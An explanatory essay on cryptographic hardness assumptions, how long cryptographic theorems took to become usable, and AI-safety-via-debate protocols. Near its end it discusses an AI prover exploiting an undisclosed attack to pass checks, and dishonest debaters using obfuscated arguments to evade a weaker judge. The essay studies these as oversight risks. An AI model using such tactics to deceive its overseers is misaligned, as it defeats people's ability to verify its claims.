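1. A customer chooses 5 as the coin's serial number and 2 as a random disguise. The customer cubes the disguise to get 8, multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, and sends the bank the remainder, 7.
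2. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and signs 7. The seventh power of 7 leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The customer divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14. A shop can cube 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so 14 is a valid signature on coin 5.

When the shop deposits the coin, the bank records its number so that nobody can spend it twice. But at the withdrawal the bank saw only 7 and 28. Coin 10 with the disguise 16 would also have produced 7, and a similar explanation exists for every other coin. The bank could not trace the payment even with unlimited computing power. (Forging coins is a different matter, because anyone who can factor the modulus can sign like the bank.)

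An ordinary PC of the 1990s could do this arithmetic easily. Chaum's company, DigiCash, licensed the system to banks, and Mark Twain Bank in St. Louis began issuing electronic dollars in 1995. The deployment lag was 13 years, shorter than for succinct arguments or multiparty computation. But only a few thousand customers and a few hundred shops joined. Neither group had much reason to use the coins while so few of the other did, and credit cards worked well enough for both. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998.

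Blind signatures came into large-scale use more than twenty years later. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, launched in 2021, hides people's browsing from websites and network operators. Its servers must check that a request comes from a paying customer without identifying which one, so Apple uses essentially Chaum's mathematics to sign blinded tokens instead of coins. This time, one company controlled the devices and issued the tokens, and could switch the system on without persuading customers to change how they paid for things.

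### The knapsack cipher and SIKE

Electronic cash lost its users even though its mathematics still worked. The knapsack cipher, which Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978, was also fast, but it proved insecure. It relied on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for every case would also solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems efficiently.

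Some lists are easy, however, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, where each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Anyone can find which of these numbers add up to a given total by repeatedly subtracting the largest unused number that fits. The owner keeps this list secret and disguises it by multiplying each number by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 31. The disguised list, 20, 30, 8, 16, is the public key. To encrypt the bits 1011, a sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and gets 44. The owner multiplies 44 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and divides by 31 to get a remainder of 23. Since 23 is 2 + 7 + 14, the first, third and fourth numbers in the secret list, the message is 1011.

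In 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to recover a usable secret list from the public one. The knapsack problem is still NP-complete, but NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and lists made by disguising an easy one have a structure that an attacker can exploit. Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that repeated the disguise many times, and Ernest Brickell did so two years later.

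SIKE lasted longer and came closer to routine use. It was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, based on work David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Its designers expected it to resist quantum computers. Each side took a secret path from one elliptic curve to another and published the final curve. The designers assumed that nobody could work out the path from the two curves. To arrive at the same key, each side also had to publish where its path sent certain points on the starting curve.

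The US standards agency NIST evaluated SIKE for several years and in July 2022 advanced it to another round. That same month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that combined a 1997 theorem with the extra points SIKE publishes. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), the attack took only an hour on a standard PC. The general problem of finding paths between curves still looks hard, and the attack doesn't work on schemes that don't publish the extra points.

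Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real browser traffic in 2019, combining it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange. An attacker would have had to break both, so the failure of SIKE alone exposed nobody, even though its weakness had gone unnoticed through eleven years of scrutiny.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The assumption that failed in October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was much more general. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It says that, for some constant $c$ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. Better algorithms might lower $c$, but never to zero. Theorists used the hypothesis to show that many other problems have no fast algorithm.

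OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving out a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction multiplying $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so no constant $c$ can work, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the exponent would still be three quarters of $n$ for a formula with $2^{64}$ variables. Earlier algorithms have an exponent of about $0.39n$, which the new bound would beat only beyond about $2^{550}$ variables. The actual algorithm is worse than this generous estimate. According to Szeider, it only tries every assignment for formulas with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

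Industrial programs solve large satisfiability problems with conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat this method.

The damage to theory is also smaller than it first seemed. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that an older hypothesis from 1990, which is still plausible, is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't come close to that speed, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Theorists can therefore still prove problems hard in their usual way, but with somewhat weaker conclusions.

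### Elliptic curves and the NSA advisory

Everyday encryption relies on the difficulty of particular problems and has never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis itself. The most widely used of these problems concerns elliptic curves. An elliptic curve has a rule for adding its points. The owner of a key adds a public starting point to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. Recovering the secret number is the discrete logarithm problem. For the common 256-bit curves, the best general methods take about $2^{128}$ operations, which no computer can perform.

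In late October a team at Bochum that included Akshima and Eike Kiltz posted a preprint that builds on the refutation of the hypothesis. kjfriedo reports in a Slovak-language news item, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, that the team's algorithm runs on ordinary computers and takes an expected time of $2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$ on a curve over a $b$-bit prime field. This is the first general method for such curves that takes less than exponential time.

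The new algorithm may be of no use against real keys. If the hidden constant in its formula were 1, it would need about $2^{152}$ operations for a 256-bit curve, more than the old methods need, and it would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. The true constant could be larger or smaller. Neither the Bochum paper nor a later one from Zhejiang University estimates how much computation the standard curve P-256 would require, and kjfriedo notes that nobody has publicly recovered a private key.

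On 2 December, the day the NSA issued its advisory on quantum-resistant encryption, it and two other US government offices stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affect. It is therefore not public whether they are related to the Bochum algorithm.

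Specialists disagree about how much to infer from the advisory's wording. Valsorda bases the warning about 256-bit curves on a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes those curves but omits RSA and the larger curve P-384, both of which the advisory accepts as temporary substitutes. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers.

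Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list would probably look the same without a new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, had received a briefing and told people to assume the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That is broader than Valsorda's reading.

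The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change quickly. That seems right on the public evidence. An asymptotic attack exists, the government has confirmed an undisclosed discovery, and nobody outside the companies and agencies involved knows how much computation an attack would take. People choosing a system to protect data for decades have to decide before that is known.

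### The quantum attack on lattices

Most organisations that leave elliptic curves are moving to lattice-based methods, chiefly ML-KEM, which NIST standardised for agreeing on secret keys. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use or support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic's quantum algorithm concerns the same family of problems, so it raised doubts about lattice-based methods two days before the NSA told people to adopt them quickly.

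The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, received the results on 16 November and published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November. The assessment explains that the attack exploits the regular structure that designers give lattices to make them efficient. The degree $n$ is the size of each repeating block in that structure, and the rank $k$ is the number of blocks. For a fixed rank, the attack's running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected.

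ML-KEM uses blocks of degree 256, for which $n^{\log n}$ is only $2^{64}$. But this formula leaves out the constants and the dependence on rank, which account for nearly all of the operations required. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible.

The growth rate also matters less for ML-KEM, which becomes more secure by adding blocks while $n$ stays at 256. Many homomorphic encryption systems instead use a single block with a degree in the thousands. An improved attack could threaten them more, although its success would also depend on how much noise they use. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without this structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for those lattices.

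Another AI-discovered attack from 2026 came much closer to practice. HAWK, a candidate for a standard method of signing messages, was also based on structured lattices. The blog Cryptography Engineering describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, so a key designed to withstand $2^{128}$ steps might withstand only about $2^{64}$. The model's code recovered keys from a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. Doubling the key size would repair the scheme but sacrifice the efficiency that was the main reason to adopt it. The attack combined known techniques and needed no new mathematics, which suggests that human experts had not had time to try everything.

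### Which guarantees survive a broken assumption

A tool can therefore be deployable one year and not the next, even if nobody changes it. Replacing it is slow, since new cryptographic algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to integrate, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers. For this reason, CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, as Google and Cloudflare did with SIKE, and designing systems so that engineers can replace one part quickly.

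Some guarantees don't depend on any problem being hard, so they aren't vulnerable in this way. The same tool often has both kinds of guarantee.

| Tool | Safe whatever algorithms anyone discovers | Depends on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chaum's cash | customers' anonymity | preventing forged coins |
| Pinocchio-style proofs | secrecy of the prover's data, if the setup was honest | soundness |
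| Interactive proofs for "muggles" | soundness | nothing |
| Secret sharing between servers | secrecy, if too few servers collude | nothing |
| Homomorphic encryption | none of its secrecy | secrecy |
| Efficient program obfuscation | none of its secrecy | secrecy |

These guarantees cover the mathematics, and a working system may need more. The servers in the Danish auction held secret shares that no algorithm could decode without other shares, but the farmers' computers sent those shares over the internet under ordinary encryption. An eavesdropper who recorded the traffic and later broke the encryption could reconstruct the bids.

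An attack discovered later does more damage to encryption than to proofs. Someone can store encrypted messages today and read them in ten years, but a proof that a verifier accepted before anyone knew how to forge it is still good evidence afterwards. This ought to favour using succinct arguments to supervise AI, since the hardness assumption has to hold only until the verifier has checked the proof. However, the prover would be an AI, and AI systems found several of the attacks of 2026. A prover that discovered a new attack could use it before any person knew that the assumption had failed. The older interactive proofs are sound without any hardness assumption, which matters more against such a prover than it did when only people were likely to cheat.

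## How long the successes took and what drove them

Succinct arguments, multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption took between 12 and 24 years to go from a feasibility proof to a first real use. Two other successes are public-key encryption, which nearly everybody uses, and lattice encryption, the most recent of the five to become routine.

### Public-key encryption

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper that described a cipher with two keys, a public one for locking messages and a private one for unlocking them. They had a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, but no working two-key cipher. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one, RSA, in the spring of 1977.

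The first users had unusual needs and large budgets. Diffie's *Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* describes how Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on the control of US nuclear weapons, announced an RSA circuit board in 1979. Sandia wanted seismometers on Soviet soil to sign their readings, so that the host country could read the data but not alter it. Around 1980, AT&T began protecting its telephone signalling with devices that used Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and the manufacturer Racal-Milgo offered RSA in an encryption device. Deployment therefore took about three years.

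RSA ran about a thousand times slower than the standard cipher of the day, so engineers used it only to send a short key and encrypted the message itself with the faster one. Diffie had expected somebody to find a public-key system fast enough to make this unnecessary, but nobody did.

Ordinary customers took much longer to arrive. According to *Inside the Encryption Wars* (Bidzos, 2022), RSA's inventors started a company in 1982 that was running out of money by 1985 because the market was less ready than they had thought. Jim Bidzos joined in January 1986 and later ran the company. It shipped its first product that July and licensed RSA to Netscape in 1994. In March 1995 Netscape's browser began encrypting connections, so that people could send credit card numbers to shops they had never dealt with. *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* (van Oorschot) dates the technology's first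 large effect on society to that release, 18 years after RSA.

British government cryptographers had found the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970 and a version of RSA by 1973, and kept both secret. Van Oorschot notes that there is no evidence that they recognised the idea's value for distributing keys.

### Lattice encryption

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, so cryptographers needed replacements. In 2005 Oded Regev published an encryption scheme that hides a secret in equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is $s = 3$ and $t = 5$, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Two correct equations would be $2s + 4t = 9$ and $5s + 3t = 13$. The key's owner changes each right-hand side by one before publishing, to 10 and 12. Someone who solves the published equations by school algebra gets $s = 11$ and $t = 14$ instead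 of 3 and 5. An attacker could still find this secret by trying every pair, but nobody knows a practical method when there are hundreds of unknowns.

Regev also proved that anyone who could solve random systems of this kind could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. The knapsack cipher never had such a proof, and Shamir was able to break it because its typical cases were easy.

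Regev's original scheme needed large keys to encrypt a single bit. In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev gave the equations a repeating pattern, so that a short list of numbers could describe a large block of them. FrodoKEM, a modern scheme without the pattern, has a public key of 15,632 bytes at its middle security level. The standard ML-KEM has the pattern, and its key at the corresponding level is 1,184 bytes. (This pattern is the structure that Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits.)

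Google began testing Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, on Chrome users' traffic in August 2023. Adrian (2023), in *Intent to Experiment*, said the purpose was to protect current traffic against future quantum computers, so this counts as real use, 18 years after Regev's paper. By May 2024, Kyber was on by default in desktop Chrome. Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* mentions that the change exposed old bugs in several makes of network equipment. The US standard followed in August 2024. Certificates, which prove a website's identity, are further behind. In February 2026, Google was in the first of three phases of introducing quantum-resistant ones (Google, 2026).

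### Seven deployment lags

The table adds electronic cash and private information retrieval, which also reached real users. Some dates are approximate, especially for first implementations, because a research group may have had running code before it published anything.

| Result | Posed | Proved feasible | First implementation | First real use | Routine use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
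| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1977 | 1979 | about 1980 | 1995 | 3 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1978 | 2009 | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 | 12 |
| Electronic cash | 1982 | 1982 | by 1994 | 1995 | never | 13 |
| Lattice encryption | 1994 | 2005 | by 2012 | 2023 | 2024 | 18 |
| Multiparty computation | 1982 | 1987 | 2004 | 2008 | about 2021, for guarding keys | 21 |
| Succinct arguments | 1985 | 1992 | 2012 | 2016 | early 2020s, on blockchains | 24 |
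| Private information retrieval | 1982 | 1995 | by 2007 | 2024 | 2024 | 29 |
| Program obfuscation | 2001 | 2020 | 2014, of designs without a proof | none | none | at least 6 |

The median of the seven completed lags is 18 years, and it doesn't depend much on the disputable dates. Dating the first real use of public-key encryption to Netscape raises its lag from 3 years to 18, and counting only homomorphic encryption that uses bootstrapping raises its lag from 12 years to 16, but the median is still 18.

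Seven is a very small sample, though. If these were random draws from all successful results, there would be a seven in eight chance that the true median lag was between 12 and 24 years, the second-shortest and second-longest lags in the sample.

### Adding the results nobody uses

The median of the successes leaves out results that nobody has used. A standard way to include such cases is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

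Three unused results from cryptography can be added to the seven. Obfuscation has gone unused for six years so far, which makes it an ordinary censored case. But attackers broke the knapsack cipher and SIKE before anyone relied on them, so their wait will never end and they should stay in the count permanently.

The calculation starts with all ten results unused. Each time one comes into use, the share still unused is multiplied by the fraction of the remaining results that stayed unused. One result comes into use at 3 years, leaving nine of the ten, or 90%. Obfuscation drops out of the count at 6 years, which leaves eight results but does not change the share. When homomorphic encryption comes into use at 12 years, the share falls to $0.9 \times 7/8$, about 79%.

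| Years since proof | Results still in the count | What happened | Share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | public-key encryption used | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | obfuscation leaves the count | 90% |
| 12 | 8 | homomorphic encryption used | 79% |
| 13 | 7 | electronic cash used | 68% |
| 18 | 6 | lattice encryption used | 56% |
| 21 | 5 | multiparty computation used | 45% |
| 24 | 4 | succinct arguments used | 34% |
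| 29 | 3 | private information retrieval used | 23% |

The share falls below half at 21 years, so the estimated median rises from 18 years to 21. The last line matters more than this small change, because it implies that nearly a quarter of results would still be unused after 29 years. Obfuscation barely affects the estimate, because its six-year wait is shorter than the wait for all but one of the successful results.

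### When the clock starts and who chose the list

Measured from when someone posed the problem, the seven waits become 4, 13, 26, 29, 31, 42 and 43 years, with a median of 29. The two broken ciphers no longer count separately, because other ciphers solved the problems they were meant to solve. The wait for obfuscation is 25 years so far, counting from when Barak and colleagues posed the problem, and including it leaves the median at 29. Even this median understates the wait for unsolved problems, because every problem in the table eventually got its proof.

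The larger weakness is that these cases are all famous. People remember succinct arguments partly because they are now useful, while a theorem from 1990 that nobody implemented rarely appears in a history. Adding five forgotten results, each unused for 30 years or more, would keep the share of unused results above one half throughout the table, so the estimate would have no median. Finding five would be easy, since cryptographers publish thousands of papers a year, but it would be hard to decide which theorems were ever meant for use.

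The list is also biased in the other direction, because results that became practical quickly don't get remembered as impractical. One example is differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Chawla and colleagues date it to 2006 and describe its use in the 2020 US census, but the Census Bureau had already applied it to a map of commuting in 2008. Adding that two-year lag to the seven successes lowers their median to 15.5 years. Recent results also bias the list, because a theorem from 2015 can only be on it today if it took 11 years or less to become practical.

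### Larger samples

*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, which avoided relying on hand-picked cases. About 80% of the articles that had been cited at least once were linked to a later patent, typically through a chain of two to four citations. This suggests that most research with any influence has some connection to technology. But patents cite papers mainly for the legal purpose of establishing what is new, and a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. For example, MIT received its patent on RSA in 1983, and the company selling RSA nearly ran out of money two years later.

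*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) measures progress in algorithms more directly. It follows 113 families of algorithms, drawn from 57 textbooks, through the research literature. A family is all the methods for solving one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all since the first method. Another 14% had improved enormously, mostly because a polynomial-time method replaced an exponential-time one. Progress came in rare, large jumps, while hardware improved steadily.

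The share of families that had improved faster than computer hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% for inputs of a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

These figures ignore constant factors, so Sherry and Thompson checked whether asymptotically better methods tend to have worse constants. They found almost no such tendency in the 65% of families where they could count the steps. Galactic algorithms are therefore exceptions among textbook algorithms. Sherry and Thompson warn that the families they couldn't measure may be worse. The finding also may not extend to cryptography's feasibility results, because textbook authors choose methods that students might use, and nobody could have run the PCP theorem's early constructions.

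A modest constant factor can also cancel a modest asymptotic gain. *Implementation and Brief Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* (2025) compares Dijkstra's method, the usual way to find shortest routes through a network, with a newer one. On sparse networks of $n$ points, Dijkstra's time grows as $n \log n$ and the new method's as $n \log^{2/3} n$. If the new method's constant is $r$ times larger, it is faster only when $\log_2 n$ exceeds $r^3$. That requires more than 256 points for $r = 2$, about 134 million for $r = 3$, and $2^{125}$ for $r = 5$, which is too many to store.

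### What made the difference

The largest efficiency gains came from new mathematical representations. Succinct arguments became usable after the 2013 encoding, and giving lattice keys a repeating pattern made them far smaller. Homomorphic encryption needed several new schemes after Gentry's. Public-key encryption is the exception, since the RSA in Netscape's browser used the same basic arithmetic as the RSA of 1977.

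Users also accepted weaker guarantees than the theorems offered. Zcash's users trusted the people who ran its setup, the Danish farmers trusted three server operators to follow instructions, and ML-KEM's users accept an extra assumption about patterned lattices. These cases suggest, but don't establish, that relaxing the requirements will usually make an impractical method usable. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea by examining how much faster 118 standard problems can be solved if a slightly wrong answer is acceptable.

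Accepting an approximate answer sometimes saves a huge amount of computation. Finding the shortest tour of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, but a method that guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Overall, though, only about a fifth of the problems had benefited. That proportion may not carry over to cryptography, because an approximate answer is a different kind of concession from a trusted setup, but it shows that some problems stay hard even when the requirements are relaxed.

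In every success, somebody found a small, specialised task for which the method was worth its overhead. Browsers use public-key methods, including lattice ones, to agree on a short key rather than to encrypt whole pages. The sugar beet auction needed only about 12 secret comparisons, and Apple's phones look up one kind of record.

General-purpose compilers mattered less for first use than their prominence in research papers suggests. Fairplay and Pinocchio let programmers write fairly ordinary code, but specialists designed the computations for the auction and Zcash by hand. Good tools helped more in moving from first use to routine use. In 1987 RSA's company began selling a toolkit that Bidzos calls a "cryptographer in a box", and by 1991 its customers included Microsoft, Apple and Sun.

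Faster hardware contributed most to public-key encryption, whose arithmetic barely changed. Writing in *Forbes* in 1995, Garfinkel credited cheap microprocessors with handling the millions of calculations that a message typically needed. Walfish and Blumberg also gave faster computers some of the credit for the revival of "paper-only" algorithms in their own field. But hardware can explain only a small part of the progress in succinct arguments. If computers double in speed every two years, a gain of 20 orders of magnitude takes about 130 years. Two-party computation is an intermediate case, having gone from about 600 gates a second in 2004 to 3 million in 2018. That is a factor of 5,000, and doubling every two years would account for a factor of only 128.

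The last requirement is someone willing to pay, or at least someone able to switch the system on. Encrypted email and encrypted messaging use much the same mathematics, but email encryption, on sale since 1986, still doesn't work between most people because thousands of organisations would have to agree on whose keys to trust. WhatsApp encrypted the messages of more than a billion users in April 2016 without asking them to do anything. Governments can also delay a technology's adoption. Bidzos describes years of NSA resistance to RSA, and the US did not relax its export rules for strong encryption in ordinary software until January 2000.

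### Whether demand decided the timing

A lack of demand may explain most of the delay, and cryptographers might have made these tools practical much earlier if someone had paid them to. Multiparty computation and succinct arguments allow a rough test of this, because multiparty computation went years without an obvious customer, while succinct arguments gained wealthy ones.

Multiparty computation had its general theorem in 1987, but its first notable general-purpose system, Fairplay, did not appear until 2004. Fairplay relied mainly on ideas from the 1980s and compared two numbers in 1.25 seconds on ordinary PCs. Computers ten years older were perhaps 32 times slower, so the same comparison would have taken about 40 seconds in 1994, which is slow but bearable for an important negotiation. By the same reckoning, the half-hour auction of 2008 would have taken 16 hours in 1998. The organisers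 could have run it overnight, although few farmers could have submitted bids online. Much of the delay seems to have come from a lack of demand, since the auction happened once a change in farm policy had created a need for it.

The early history of succinct arguments fits poorly with the theory that paying customers drive progress. No customer in the 1990s could have bought a usable system at any price, because the necessary mathematics didn't exist. The ideas that removed most of the computational overhead had appeared by 2013, before any blockchain company was paying for them. Walfish and Blumberg thank the US Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation for funding their own work. Blockchain money came after Zcash launched in 2016. The roughly thousandfold speedup for hashing since then is large, but the gain made before there were customers was far larger.

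The comparison is imperfect because rivals have to cooperate to use multiparty computation, while a single company can adopt succinct arguments, and because the two fields matured on different generations of computers. Still, demand seems to have determined the timing only once engineering could make the methods efficient enough to use. Obfuscation supports this reading. Chawla and colleagues list uses for it that companies would pay for, including preventing illegal copying and replacing tamper-proof hardware, but there is still no general-purpose obfuscator on the market.

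## Checking a stronger AI by debate and interactive proofs

Several alignment schemes make an AI the prover and a person the verifier, but the person has to judge claims that depend on human opinion. Nobody can turn "this contract is fair" into a circuit, so succinct arguments cannot check it. Since 2018 researchers have mostly tried to solve this by having a second AI argue against the first. In 2026 cryptographers found ways to do without the second AI for some kinds of task.

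### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and only that system wins.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of argument and never sees the huge number of others the debaters could have raised. If both debaters choose their best points, that one line is evidence about all the rest. The scheme depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treated that assumption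 as something to test.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes both debaters play perfectly. With one AI supplying evidence, such a judge can settle any question whose answer has an efficiently checkable proof. With two AIs arguing for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

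Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a stronger AI's claim. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six.

1. Alice has to say how many are in each half. She correctly gives four below 8, so she must claim three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. She claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second claim.
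4. She says that 14 is not prime, so she must claim that 15 is. The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so he may have to count the primes himself. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the known methods take exponential time.

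The post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks oversight schemes by the problems they could solve with perfect play. One reader objected that no machine anyone can build is likely to play perfectly on such problems, so a proof about perfect players does not establish that real ones are safe. Another reader replied that such results still count for something, because people reasonably place more trust in a training method that would find the best policy given unlimited computing power and data. Irving and colleagues had themselves described the complexity results as analogies.

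They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six and 85.2% with four, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies about each image.

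The liar had to commit to a digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The setting also favoured honesty in a way that conversation does not, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not invent one.

### Debate without perfect players

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of perfect play. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is.

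In outline, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and a person checks that step. If justifying a legal contract takes 10,000 steps, the person can judge one step instead of all 10,000. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say about the other steps, so nobody has to judge those. One version of the theorem allows for human judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the team checked that version in Lean.

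The main condition is that the AI can write an argument that a careful person could in principle check in full. An AI that had learned to recognise tumours from millions of scans might be right and still have no such argument. Writing out the whole argument is also laborious, whereas in the 2018 game a programmer would only have to defend the function that a critic attacked, then one line of that function, and then perhaps the version number of a software library, which a person could look up.

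### Obfuscated arguments

Narrowing an argument in this way can let a liar go undetected. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, using prime numbers as an example. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual factor.

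Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and RSA is secure only because nobody can do that. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the right range, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. After 20 rounds, the chance that he has chosen the right range every time is one in $10^{20}$. Alice does all this without knowing where the factor is either.

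The problem isn't confined to number theory. It arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing it, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They proposed a different game to deal with it:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
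3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim.
4. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

Alice's reward in each round depends on how far off Bob was, and she loses if she names the wrong direction. In the example, Bob can be sure that the number isn't prime and still give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which range is the exception, so she will usually pick one where Bob is only 10 percentage points off. If she repeats the trick inside that range, he will be off by about one point, so her hidden lie brings her almost no reward.

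The theorem shows that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using much more computing power than the prover. It also shows that an honest prover can win if she can answer all the smaller questions correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number $\rho$. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps fails if any step is wrong. If it contains one error, equally likely to be in any step, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but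 the proof is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

If a prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the protocol therefore excludes much careful reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

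Even stable arguments can take a lot of computation to judge. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels, so five levels with $\rho = 4$ need about 1,000 debates. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 128 for two claims, about 164,000 for five and about 11 billion for ten.

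The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and are coauthors of the July 2026 version. Anyone who had relied on the original would have depended on an unproved guarantee for about a year.

### From winning a game to learning the truth

These theorems describe how good players would behave, but developers need to know what training will produce. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base such an argument on debate. The theorems could supply only part of the argument. The developer would also have to show that training converges and explores enough possible behaviour.

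*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined training directly. In its model, the debaters have to infer the judge's standard from a series of verdicts. Opposing debaters could never learn to answer some problems that cooperating debaters could learn to answer after a fixed number of mistakes. When the debaters cooperate, the second one raises relevant objections in good faith and doesn't try to win.

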